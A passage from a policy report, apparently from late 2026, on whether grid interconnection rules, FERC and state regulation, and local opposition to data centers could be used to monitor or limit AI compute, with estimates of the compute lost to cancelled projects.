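| Contract and tariff | The customer reserves capacity and agrees to deposits and minimum payments | The utility and the state commission |
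| New lines | The utility builds lines and substations | State siting agencies, and FERC on how customers share transmission costs |
| New power plants | Plant owners go through separate studies and apply for permits | The grid operator, state siting agencies and air regulators |
| Operation | The utility cuts the load if supply runs short | The grid operator and the utility |

PJM plays a fairly small role in connecting data centers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that the companies that own the transmission lines receive and study connection requests, each using its own procedure. PJM only tests whether the resulting local projects would harm the rest of the network.

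It isn't clear that PJM could turn a data center away even if it were short of power. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. FERC unanimously denied the complaint, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). RTO Insider reports that FERC was already considering the issues in other proceedings.

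Many requests to connect to the grid are speculative, and a developer may file the same project with several utilities. Application fees do little to discourage this. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, charges $10,000 plus a study deposit of $100,000 or more, which is trivial for a $30 billion campus.

Minimum payments reduce requests for power more effectively. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, whose territory includes Meta's Prometheus site. For up to 12 years, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. AEP Ohio later reported that requests had fallen from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. The tariff would also make a pause slightly more expensive, because an owner that switched off its chips would still owe most of the bill.

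### Federal rules for large loads

In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to speed up the connection of large loads. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules or propose better ones.

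FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at one site, connected above 69 kilovolts. It wants transmission studies for these customers to take 60 to 90 days. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains that FERC also wants each new large load to make a minimum financial contribution tied to the megawatts requested, so that other customers pay less of the grid's cost.

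FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for large loads and over the related studies. States still control retail terms, who may sell power to a data center, and where developers may build one.

This was less than the Trump administration had wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

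The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

FERC is mostly trying to connect data centers faster without harming other customers, so it is using its authority to help compute grow. The June orders cover only two of the five largest AI sites, New Carlisle and Prometheus, both in PJM. Abilene is on the Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta are in parts of the Southeast with no regional grid operator. White & Case notes that FERC left its original proceeding open for possible action in such regions.

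### The shortage in PJM

PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. It secures supply through capacity auctions, which pay power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $333, the maximum allowed, for 2027–28. The auction for 2028–29 still fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, a gap larger than the power demand of five campuses the size of Abilene.

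Even the maximum price is low for an AI company:

1,000 MW × $333 per MW-day × 365 days ≈ $122 million a year

This is about 0.4% of the cost of a gigawatt campus. High capacity prices are therefore unlikely to slow the buildout much, although they upset the households that also pay them. Delay appears to be a stronger constraint, based on a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for an emergency auction to buy more capacity. They wanted suppliers of new data centers to pay for it if those data centers had neither secured new capacity nor agreed to let PJM cut their power. Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) that PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 but delayed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay.

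Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, said PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of the original 6,800. Some of the projects no longer in the forecasts may have been speculative, while others may have been delayed or switched to their own power plants. Because the estimated shortage can shrink by 90% within months, it is a poor basis for predicting how much compute the grid will allow.

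PJM also filed a plan in August 2026 to let data centers connect before there was enough capacity for them, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. In exchange, PJM could cut the part of their load that lacked capacity during a shortage, before calling on other customers that are paid to reduce demand. PJM would have assigned the cuts to zones, while states and local distributors would have decided which customers lost power, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

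On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads to the grid. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

FERC had accepted a related service in SPP four months earlier. A utility there can choose interruptible service for a large customer for up to seven years while it arranges enough generation and transmission for a permanent supply. A company in a hurry might well accept occasional power cuts to start earlier.

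### Emergency cuts and an audit in Texas

Texas has gone further than PJM. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT, the state's grid operator, orders blackouts to protect the grid. As an emergency approaches, ERCOT can also have large customers reduce their use or switch to backup generators. The first building at Abilene was running by September 2025, so part of that campus is probably exempt from the equipment requirement.

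Power cuts like these would hardly affect AI development. A six-hour cut would lengthen a ten-day training run by about 2.5%, plus the time needed to restart from the last saved copy of the weights.

Texas regulators have since added more conditions. In June 2026 they approved rules for studying large projects in batches (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). In a July order, they allowed an AI data center to connect beside a wind farm, provided it could cut its load quickly in an emergency. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could become a template for similar projects.

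In August Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited ERCOT's queue. The queue had reached 474 gigawatts, about 23 times the combined facility power of the sites Epoch AI tracked in November. Abbott warned that the state could deny grid access to projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

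The Texas audit is good evidence that a state can quickly stop new grid connections and demand information that a compute regulator would also want, although it had nothing to do with AI safety. It is weaker evidence that Texas wants to limit compute, because in September the state's utility commission adopted connection standards softer than its March proposal. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026).

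### Power plants beside the data center

A developer can avoid much of this process by building its own power plant. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites planned to use on-site gas to avoid long connection queues. The Shackelford County and Doña Ana County sites would run on their own plants, and the developer of the Milam County site planned to supply most of its power. These three sites account for about 5.4 gigawatts, more than half of Stargate's planned capacity.

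A data center that never connects to the grid needs no utility study and doesn't enter the interconnection queue, but the utility also can't meter its power use or cut it off. The Abilene site has both gas turbines and a grid connection, so disconnecting it from the grid might only force the operator to run fewer chips. To shut down a site like Abilene, a government would also have to stop the turbines or their gas supply.

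Regulators have more control over data centers that connect directly to an existing power plant that also serves the grid. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to write clear rules for these arrangements, including services for data centers that agree to limit how much they draw from the grid. An existing plant can't withdraw capacity from the grid to serve a data center until any necessary transmission upgrades are finished, and the plant's owner has to pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. States also decide where companies can build new plants, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

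On-site plants depend on a narrow supply chain, in which GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. In December 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026, so a new customer might have to wait about four years. Data center builders have turned to smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells instead. Restricting turbine sales would be a clumsy way to limit compute because ordinary power plants need the same machines.

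Air permits apply whether or not a plant is connected to the grid, but the turbines in Memphis and Southaven show that a company can build faster than regulators act. Elon Musk's company treated many of them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without the usual permit. Mississippi's regulator accepted this for the Southaven turbines that power Colossus 2. When campaigners sued in April 2026, Colossus 2's first cluster had been ready for about six months. By mid-June the site had about four times the power capacity of that cluster. A court could still order changes, but the site had already become one of the largest in the world despite the dispute.

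Efforts to protect electricity customers may make the grid less useful for monitoring and limiting compute. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) describes state bills that would require data centers to supply part of their own power. Under a voluntary White House pledge, companies cover the costs of their power. If companies respond by building plants that are separate from the grid, utilities will know less about the largest sites and have less control over them.

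### What the grid could do for a compute cap

Refusing new grid connections would slow the growth of compute considerably if the restriction also covered on-site power plants. If no data center could get another megawatt, more efficient chips would only double compute in two years, even if owners replaced every chip each year. At the recent rate, compute would grow elevenfold over the same period.

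Such a freeze would not change breakout time at existing sites, which already have their power. FERC has also said that its reforms should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so even a strict new rule of this kind would probably not affect most operating sites.

The grid could be more useful for finding sites. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) proposed that every customer with a peak load of 50 megawatts or more within a one-mile radius should register, usually through its utility. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and 20% overhead, 50 megawatts can run about 50,000 H100e:

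50,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 0.84 kW per H100e ≈ 50,000 H100e

The computing power that 50 megawatts can support happens to match the threshold for reporting clusters in President Biden's 2023 order. A registry of sites that draw at least that much power would reveal many of the mid-sized data centers that satellite searches miss. It would also list factories, and an owner could stay below the limit by spreading chips among smaller sites more than a mile apart. With better chips, 50 megawatts would support about 70,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) a year later.

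SPP already requires more than registration. Under rules FERC accepted in January 2026, new large loads must report their power use in real time and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect them remotely. They also can't change their power use by more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told otherwise. At that rate, a gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to shut down, which is fast enough to interrupt a run that takes days.

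A shutdown through the grid would have to be almost complete, because Colossus 2 could still finish a large training run within weeks with half its chips off. Backup generators might keep some chips running after a disconnection, so on-site inspectors would have to check that the generators were off too.

Knowing when to disconnect a site is harder. An ordinary electricity meter does not distinguish training from inference, and the method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated needs about two readings a second. SPP requires utilities to install a fast-sampling device or similar equipment at each new large load, and these devices typically take at least 30 readings a second. In principle, utilities may soon have suitable instruments at some AI sites.

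A large training run can make power use rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. Under a limit on how fast a load can change, the operator would need batteries or software to smooth out these swings, which would make training harder to detect from the grid. A regulator that wanted to detect it would probably need its own meter between the batteries and the chips.

### What the law would have to change

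The Federal Power Act requires the terms of transmission service to be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. PJM's plan to cut power to some data centers before other customers ran into trouble under this standard, even though its purpose was to prevent blackouts. Cutting off a customer for training a large model would be much harder to justify. The Energy Secretary has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress wrote them for wars and power shortages, and using them to stop a training run would probably lead to a lawsuit.

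To enforce a compute cap through the electricity supply, Congress would need to pass a law making AI safety a valid reason for utilities to refuse or disconnect a customer. The law would have to override utilities' usual duty to serve customers in their territory. It would also need to cover Texas, regions without a grid operator and sites with their own power plants, or developers would build there. An AI regulator would need access to utilities' customer records, and Congress would have to decide who pays for power lines and plants that the cap left unused.

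Limiting the developer directly would be simpler. The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials set bounds on the growth of "inputs" to frontier development, which might include megawatts. Utilities would then only have to report how much power a site used and disconnect it if a regulator or court ordered it.

States could act sooner within their own borders because they already control retail electric service and the siting of data centers. A state could require a data center to disclose its owner, tenants and number of chips as a condition of service, much as Abbott threatened to do with ownership. But it could do little about a company that built in another state instead.

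### Electricity in China

China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It generates more than twice as much, and in 2025 it added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly ten times what the United States added. Much of this was wind and solar, which produce well below their full capacity on average. Even so, the 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers that SemiAnalysis mapped equal less than 1% of China's generating capacity. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so restricting new grid connections would slow them less than it would slow American companies.

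The Chinese government could use the grid against a data center more easily, since state-owned companies run almost all of it. Some local governments already tie electricity prices to AI policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips.

China has also cut off power to stop a particular kind of computing. When it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, officials in Sichuan province told power companies to stop supplying the mines. China's measured share of global mining fell to almost nothing that summer, but Cambridge University researchers estimated that it was back to about a fifth by early 2022. Some miners had evidently kept operating in secret. A gigawatt AI campus would be harder to hide, but smaller clusters could also be moved and run in secret.

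An agreement that gave China and the United States the same limit in megawatts would favor the United States. With 10 gigawatts of IT power, American companies could run about 12 million H100e if their chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Chinese companies using chips like those at Horinger could run fewer than 5 million. China would probably ask for a higher power limit or a limit on compute instead, and inspectors would then have to count the chips.

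## Local and ratepayer opposition to data centers

Data centers also need land and permits, and local governments in most of the United States strongly influence whether they get them. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that opposition from residents led to at least 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six the year before. In the first nine months of 2026, developers canceled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and land use. Few object to what AI models can do, but the campaigns could still limit compute if they stopped enough sites.

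### How opponents stop a project

Developers often need a zoning change or a special permit, so residents usually start by lobbying the county board or city council. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarizes a count by Relae, which tracks these disputes. Of 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, seven followed formal denials and four followed zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says developers increasingly withdraw before a vote because opponents in other counties could cite a public rejection.

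A local government can also declare a moratorium and stop approving data centers for a set period while officials write new rules. A moratorium can lead to a permanent ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. More than a hundred communities had enacted moratoria by June 2026, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026).

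Some of these places had no project to stop when they adopted a moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples, including Independence County, Arkansas, which paused data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border. Such moratoria don't cancel any projects at first, but they reduce the number of places where developers can build next.

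Local governments can't always block data centers. West Virginia took away their authority over data centers in 2025, as compoundimpact notes in *From opposition to participation*. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center, Stargate's Michigan campus, began weeks after a local vote against it, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

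Opponents who lose a vote can go to court. In July 2026, after protests and legal challenges, the developer QTS gave up a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia that it had been working on for years, S&P Global reports.

Residents can also make data centers more expensive by pressing states to end tax breaks or by electing utility commissioners who would charge data centers more. Taxes alone are unlikely to stop a large AI campus. A 6% sales tax on $20 billion of chips and other equipment would add $1.2 billion, or 4%, to the cost of a $30 billion campus. A year's delay would probably cost more, at over $5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus if the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a smaller site rises in proportion to size.

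### Delays at a Stargate site in New Mexico

Stargate's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, is the clearest case of opposition slowing a site meant for a frontier developer. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the delays to the air permits, a new gas pipeline and organized local opposition that slowed every step.

The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants. They asked for permits that would cap each plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. In December 2025 state regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators later ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plans to change the applications. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons.

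The fuel cells still need gas from the pipeline, but in March New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let it cross state trust land. In May federal regulators began a full review that required a study of other routes, though the pipeline company said there was no viable alternative. In June Oracle still told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029.

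Water became a separate dispute. In August the state Supreme Court paused the state's approval of well drilling for the site, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) from the Center for Biological Diversity, which had brought the case. A few weeks later the same court unanimously rejected two environmental groups' challenges to regulatory proceedings for the project, KUNM's *FRI* (2026) reports. In November the Center filed another lawsuit over the water used in construction.

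Work on the buildings has continued. In October crews were working near the cooling equipment, but construction of the power plant had not started because the state had not yet decided on the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the planned 2.2 gigawatts would power about 2.2 million H100e, more than any site has today. A two-year delay to a site that size is a serious setback for Oracle and OpenAI. Opposition did not cause all of the delay, because the project would have needed a pipeline and permits anyway.

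### State and federal pauses

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 pauses state environmental permits for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The pause applies only to projects that still needed permits and exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as medical care and education.

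Nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were in New York's grid queue in May, according to Linklaters in *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. With the chips used at Colossus 2, 12 gigawatts could run about 12 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the estimated world total. Many requests are speculative, so developers would never have built all of it. None of the five largest AI sites or the seven Stargate sites is in New York.

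The legislature wants a stricter rule and passed a one-year moratorium in June (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). The bill covers sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Rockland County Business Journal, which expected Hochul to veto it after issuing the weaker order. In early December the bill was on its way to Hochul, and many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). A 20-megawatt site could hold about 20,000 H100e, less than half the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

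Other states have been slower to act. As of July, legislators in 14 of them had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers. Six of the bills had failed, and Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed one. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that Mills would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project that already had approval. The ban would have barely affected compute, because developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in the whole state.

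In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections, which held up nearly 50 gigawatts of requests, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. State officials had to audit up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would impose a national pause. The AI Now Institute argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that federal action would deal effectively with developers who move to places with weaker rules. It cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. A data center can also raise bills for everyone its utility serves, including people who had no vote on the site.

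The proposal has gained some influential supporters since the midterms. Several incoming House leaders have urged a national moratorium, and James McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, has called for immediate change. That committee largely decides which bills reach the House floor. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

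The midterm elections included 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory.

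Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community will now hold a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 15-megawatt AI data center would reach that threshold.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote. But campaigners had chosen many of the places because people there were already worried about data centers, so the 41 measures are not a representative sample of American towns. Counts of the measures also differ, and Ruddock says they covered 13 states rather than ten.

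The elections for state office may matter more. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's largest electric utility, for the first time since 1996. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas called for a moratorium in July, before Abbott ordered his pause. Two of the five largest AI sites are in these states, Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia and Abilene in Texas. A ban on new construction would leave both running, though it might stop their owners from expanding them.

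Nationally, Democrats won both houses of Congress after many of their candidates campaigned for limits on data centers. It is hard to tell how much the issue helped, because voters were also worried about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that positions on data centers decide elections. Candidates in both parties still campaigned on the subject, which may matter as much to a developer looking for a site as whether it decides elections.

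### What the polls asked

Polling also suggests that most Americans oppose data centers, at least nearby ones (TechRadar, *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*).

People's answers about a data center in their own neighborhood are weak evidence of their views on national policy, because many would object to an airport or a prison next door while accepting that the country needs some. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. This question was closer to one about limiting compute, but companies could still train larger models on existing chips during a construction ban, so even this poll doesn't show that people would support a compute cap or a pause in AI development.

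### Three ways of counting disrupted projects

The main trackers count different things. Relae and Heatmap Pro, the research service behind Heatmap News' figures, count cancellations. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts blocked and delayed projects together.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | – | Cancellations |
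| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion | Cancellations |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancellations |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed projects |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed projects |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed projects |

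Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 disrupted projects in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune reported just over 20 cancellations in the same period. If both counts are about right, more than two-thirds of the disrupted projects had been delayed but not canceled. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check how it classified each project.

Even trackers that count only cancellations disagree. Heatmap Pro puts the value of projects canceled in the third quarter at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. Heatmap's survey may be more thorough, but a few huge proposals can also change a total by tens of billions of dollars, whether or not the developers had the money to build them. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest.

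The trend is also unclear. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, and its count of opposition groups, which had more than doubled early in the year, rose only from 833 to 843. However, the projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's figures show cancellations rising sharply over the summer.

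### How much compute was lost

For 2025, Heatmap Pro's 25 cancellations came to at least 4.7 gigawatts. The 2026 total is in dollars, so converting it to power requires an assumption about cost:

Power canceled = announced investment ÷ cost per gigawatt

If developers included the chips in their announced figures, the $260 billion in canceled projects would come to about 9 gigawatts, using Epoch AI's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. But many developers provide only the buildings and power equipment. Vantage announced $25 billion for its 2-gigawatt Stargate campus, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the canceled projects would come to about 21 gigawatts. The table compares this range with estimates of what developers are still planning and building.

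| US data centers | Facility power or demand |
|---|---|
| Canceled in 2025 after local opposition | At least 4.7 GW |
| Canceled in January–September 2026 after local opposition | Roughly 9–21 GW |
| Under construction in primary markets | 7.5 GW |
| Added to the disclosed pipeline in the first quarter of 2026 | 36 GW |
| Under active development | About 130 GW |
| All disclosed projects | 331 GW |

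The construction figure comes from the property firm CBRE, as reported by Data Center Frontier in *CBRE*. The figure is a record for the established data center regions, and tenants have already leased 80% of the space. The last three rows come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, as reported by the American Public Power Association. Developers added more capacity to the pipeline in one quarter than opposition stopped in nine months, even by the high estimate.

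The canceled projects equal 7–16% of capacity under active development. World AI compute doubles about every seven months, so losing that share of new capacity would set growth back by roughly three to eight weeks. This rough estimate assumes that all the canceled projects were AI sites that developers would have finished and didn't replace. The loss would be larger if it included canceled projects with no disclosed value, and smaller if developers moved some projects elsewhere.

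Knuhtsen and colleagues think the loss is much smaller. In the six months before June 2026, their forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for leased sites changed by less than 5%. They argue that most canceled projects had no equipment on order, no grid connection agreement and no realistic chance of opening in 2026.

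This is good evidence that opposition had little effect on the supply of compute in 2026, but it provides little evidence about 2028. A data center can take more than four years to finish after the land is bought, so a forecast for the end of 2026 would hardly change even if towns rejected every new proposal that year. The analysis also predates New York's order, the Texas pause and the November votes. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, so it has better data than most but also a reason to criticize rival estimates.

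Future cancellations could have a larger effect. Heatmap found that about $1 trillion of projects faced opposition in October, and that about half of the projects opposed in 2026 were canceled. If about half of the $1 trillion were canceled too, developers would lose another 17 to 40 gigawatts. Forty gigawatts is about 30% of the capacity under active development, or three and a half months of growth in compute.

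### Canceled or moved?

When a developer cancels a data center site, the computing capacity may still be built elsewhere. Large developers keep land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how they respond to opposition by changing the design, moving to a friendlier county or choosing old industrial land that needs fewer approvals. A project that moves can count as a cancellation in one county and a new proposal in the next. The AI Now Institute makes the same point about local moratoria in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, and concludes that states should impose larger ones.

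Opposition has not clearly stopped any frontier training site outright. The five largest AI sites are all running. Of the seven Stargate sites, the six planned for more than a gigawatt are either running or under construction, including the ones in New Mexico and Michigan that met strong opposition. QTS's project in Virginia was big enough to have become a major AI site, but QTS builds data centers for other companies, and a tenant might have used it for ordinary cloud services.

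Developers also have a financial reason to fight harder for the projects that are furthest along. A company that has ordered chips and signed a 20-year lease can lose far more from a delay than one that has only an option on farmland. Opposition is therefore most effective early, before anyone knows which proposals will matter for frontier AI.

### What companies are offering

On November 5, two days after the elections, OpenAI published commitments to communities near its data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It repeated a January promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, and added financial guarantees to protect other customers if a project falls through. OpenAI also promised to use less power when demand is high.

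OpenAI also says it will stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, except for narrower protections for security and trade secrets. Developers have often used these agreements, which keep residents from learning about a project until late in the process. OpenAI has also committed to publishing construction plans and noise forecasts before building starts, and to issuing a "local compact" for each site with annual updates. It wants lawmakers to require some of these measures from the whole industry.

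Earlier disclosure would help outsiders find sites and follow their construction, but they wouldn't learn how many chips a building holds or what those chips are doing. A company could call that information a trade secret. A regulator might still find it easier to add a chip count to an existing public report than to create a new reporting system.

Anthropic promised in February to cover increases in electricity prices, and Google has said it will pay for the power and grid upgrades for a new $17 billion data center in Wyoming. Some companies also pay for local infrastructure. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. The plant cost about 0.1% as much as a gigawatt AI campus, so companies could afford to offer communities far more.

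### A brake on compute or a dispute over bills

Opposition to data centers is arguably the first real constraint on compute. No government has capped the industry's chips, but towns, counties and two states, New York and Texas, have stopped or paused projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They did so despite the tax revenue and jobs offered, and both Republican and Democratic areas have adopted restrictions. Wood Mackenzie found that additions to the US data center pipeline fell 19% in the first quarter of 2026, partly because established developers faced a more difficult regulatory environment.

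Most opponents want changes that companies can make without using less compute. A developer could pay the full cost of a gigawatt campus's power, recycle its water, install quieter cooling equipment and build farther from houses, and still use the campus to train the largest model in the world.

Offers of this kind have not worked well so far. OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises on electricity costs early in the year, and voters still rejected data centers almost everywhere in November. Many voters may not have heard of the promises, or may not have trusted them, and most developers had made no such commitments. Better terms will probably win over some communities, particularly poorer ones that need the tax revenue, but places that have passed permanent bans will be harder to persuade.

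Critics with different politics doubt that moratoria are the right tool. The Brookings Institution article *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, 2026) argues for holding companies accountable instead. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) says blocking construction won't bring AI under democratic control. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that would hold back innovation without resolving the disputes over resources.

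Brookings' objection is strong for anyone who wants to limit dangerous training. The state learns nothing from New York's order about which models companies train in existing data centers, and the order doesn't lengthen the breakout time at those sites. Supporters could answer that a pause gives legislators time to write oversight rules, and that companies will negotiate more seriously while they can't build. This would work only if legislators used the time for AI rules, but New York's study covers the grid, water, air quality and host communities.

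Opposition may still make governments more willing to regulate compute. A governor who has already paused new data centers has less to fear from the industry's warnings about lost investment, and groups worried about electricity bills could support a law that also requires companies to report their chips. But those groups could just as easily accept a deal that lowers electricity bills and does not restrict AI training. AI safety campaigners would be relying on allies whose main demands are much easier to meet than their own.

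Local size limits could also make monitoring harder, because a developer that couldn't build one large campus might build several smaller data centers instead, which would be harder for inspectors to find. A 24-megawatt data center, for example, would be legal in the four Ohio communities that set their limit at 25 megawatts, and it could hold about 24,000 H100e.

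## Whether frontier training stays in a few sites

Local size limits, slow grid connections and the risk of attack all give developers reasons to spread out their chips. Most plans for monitoring compute assume that a frontier training run needs a large site that outsiders can find. That assumption is safest when chips must exchange data every few seconds, but newer training methods let them do so much less often.

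A developer could spread a training run across a few large campuses joined by dedicated fiber, across many mid-sized data centers, or across volunteers' computers connected over the internet. Only runs across joined campuses have come close to frontier scale.

| Arrangement | Largest known example | Size | Cost of spreading out | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined campuses | Gemini 2.5, in several nearby buildings | A frontier run in 2025 | At most 5% more time in a model with 23 sites | Largest runs may need 4–16 GW by 2030 |
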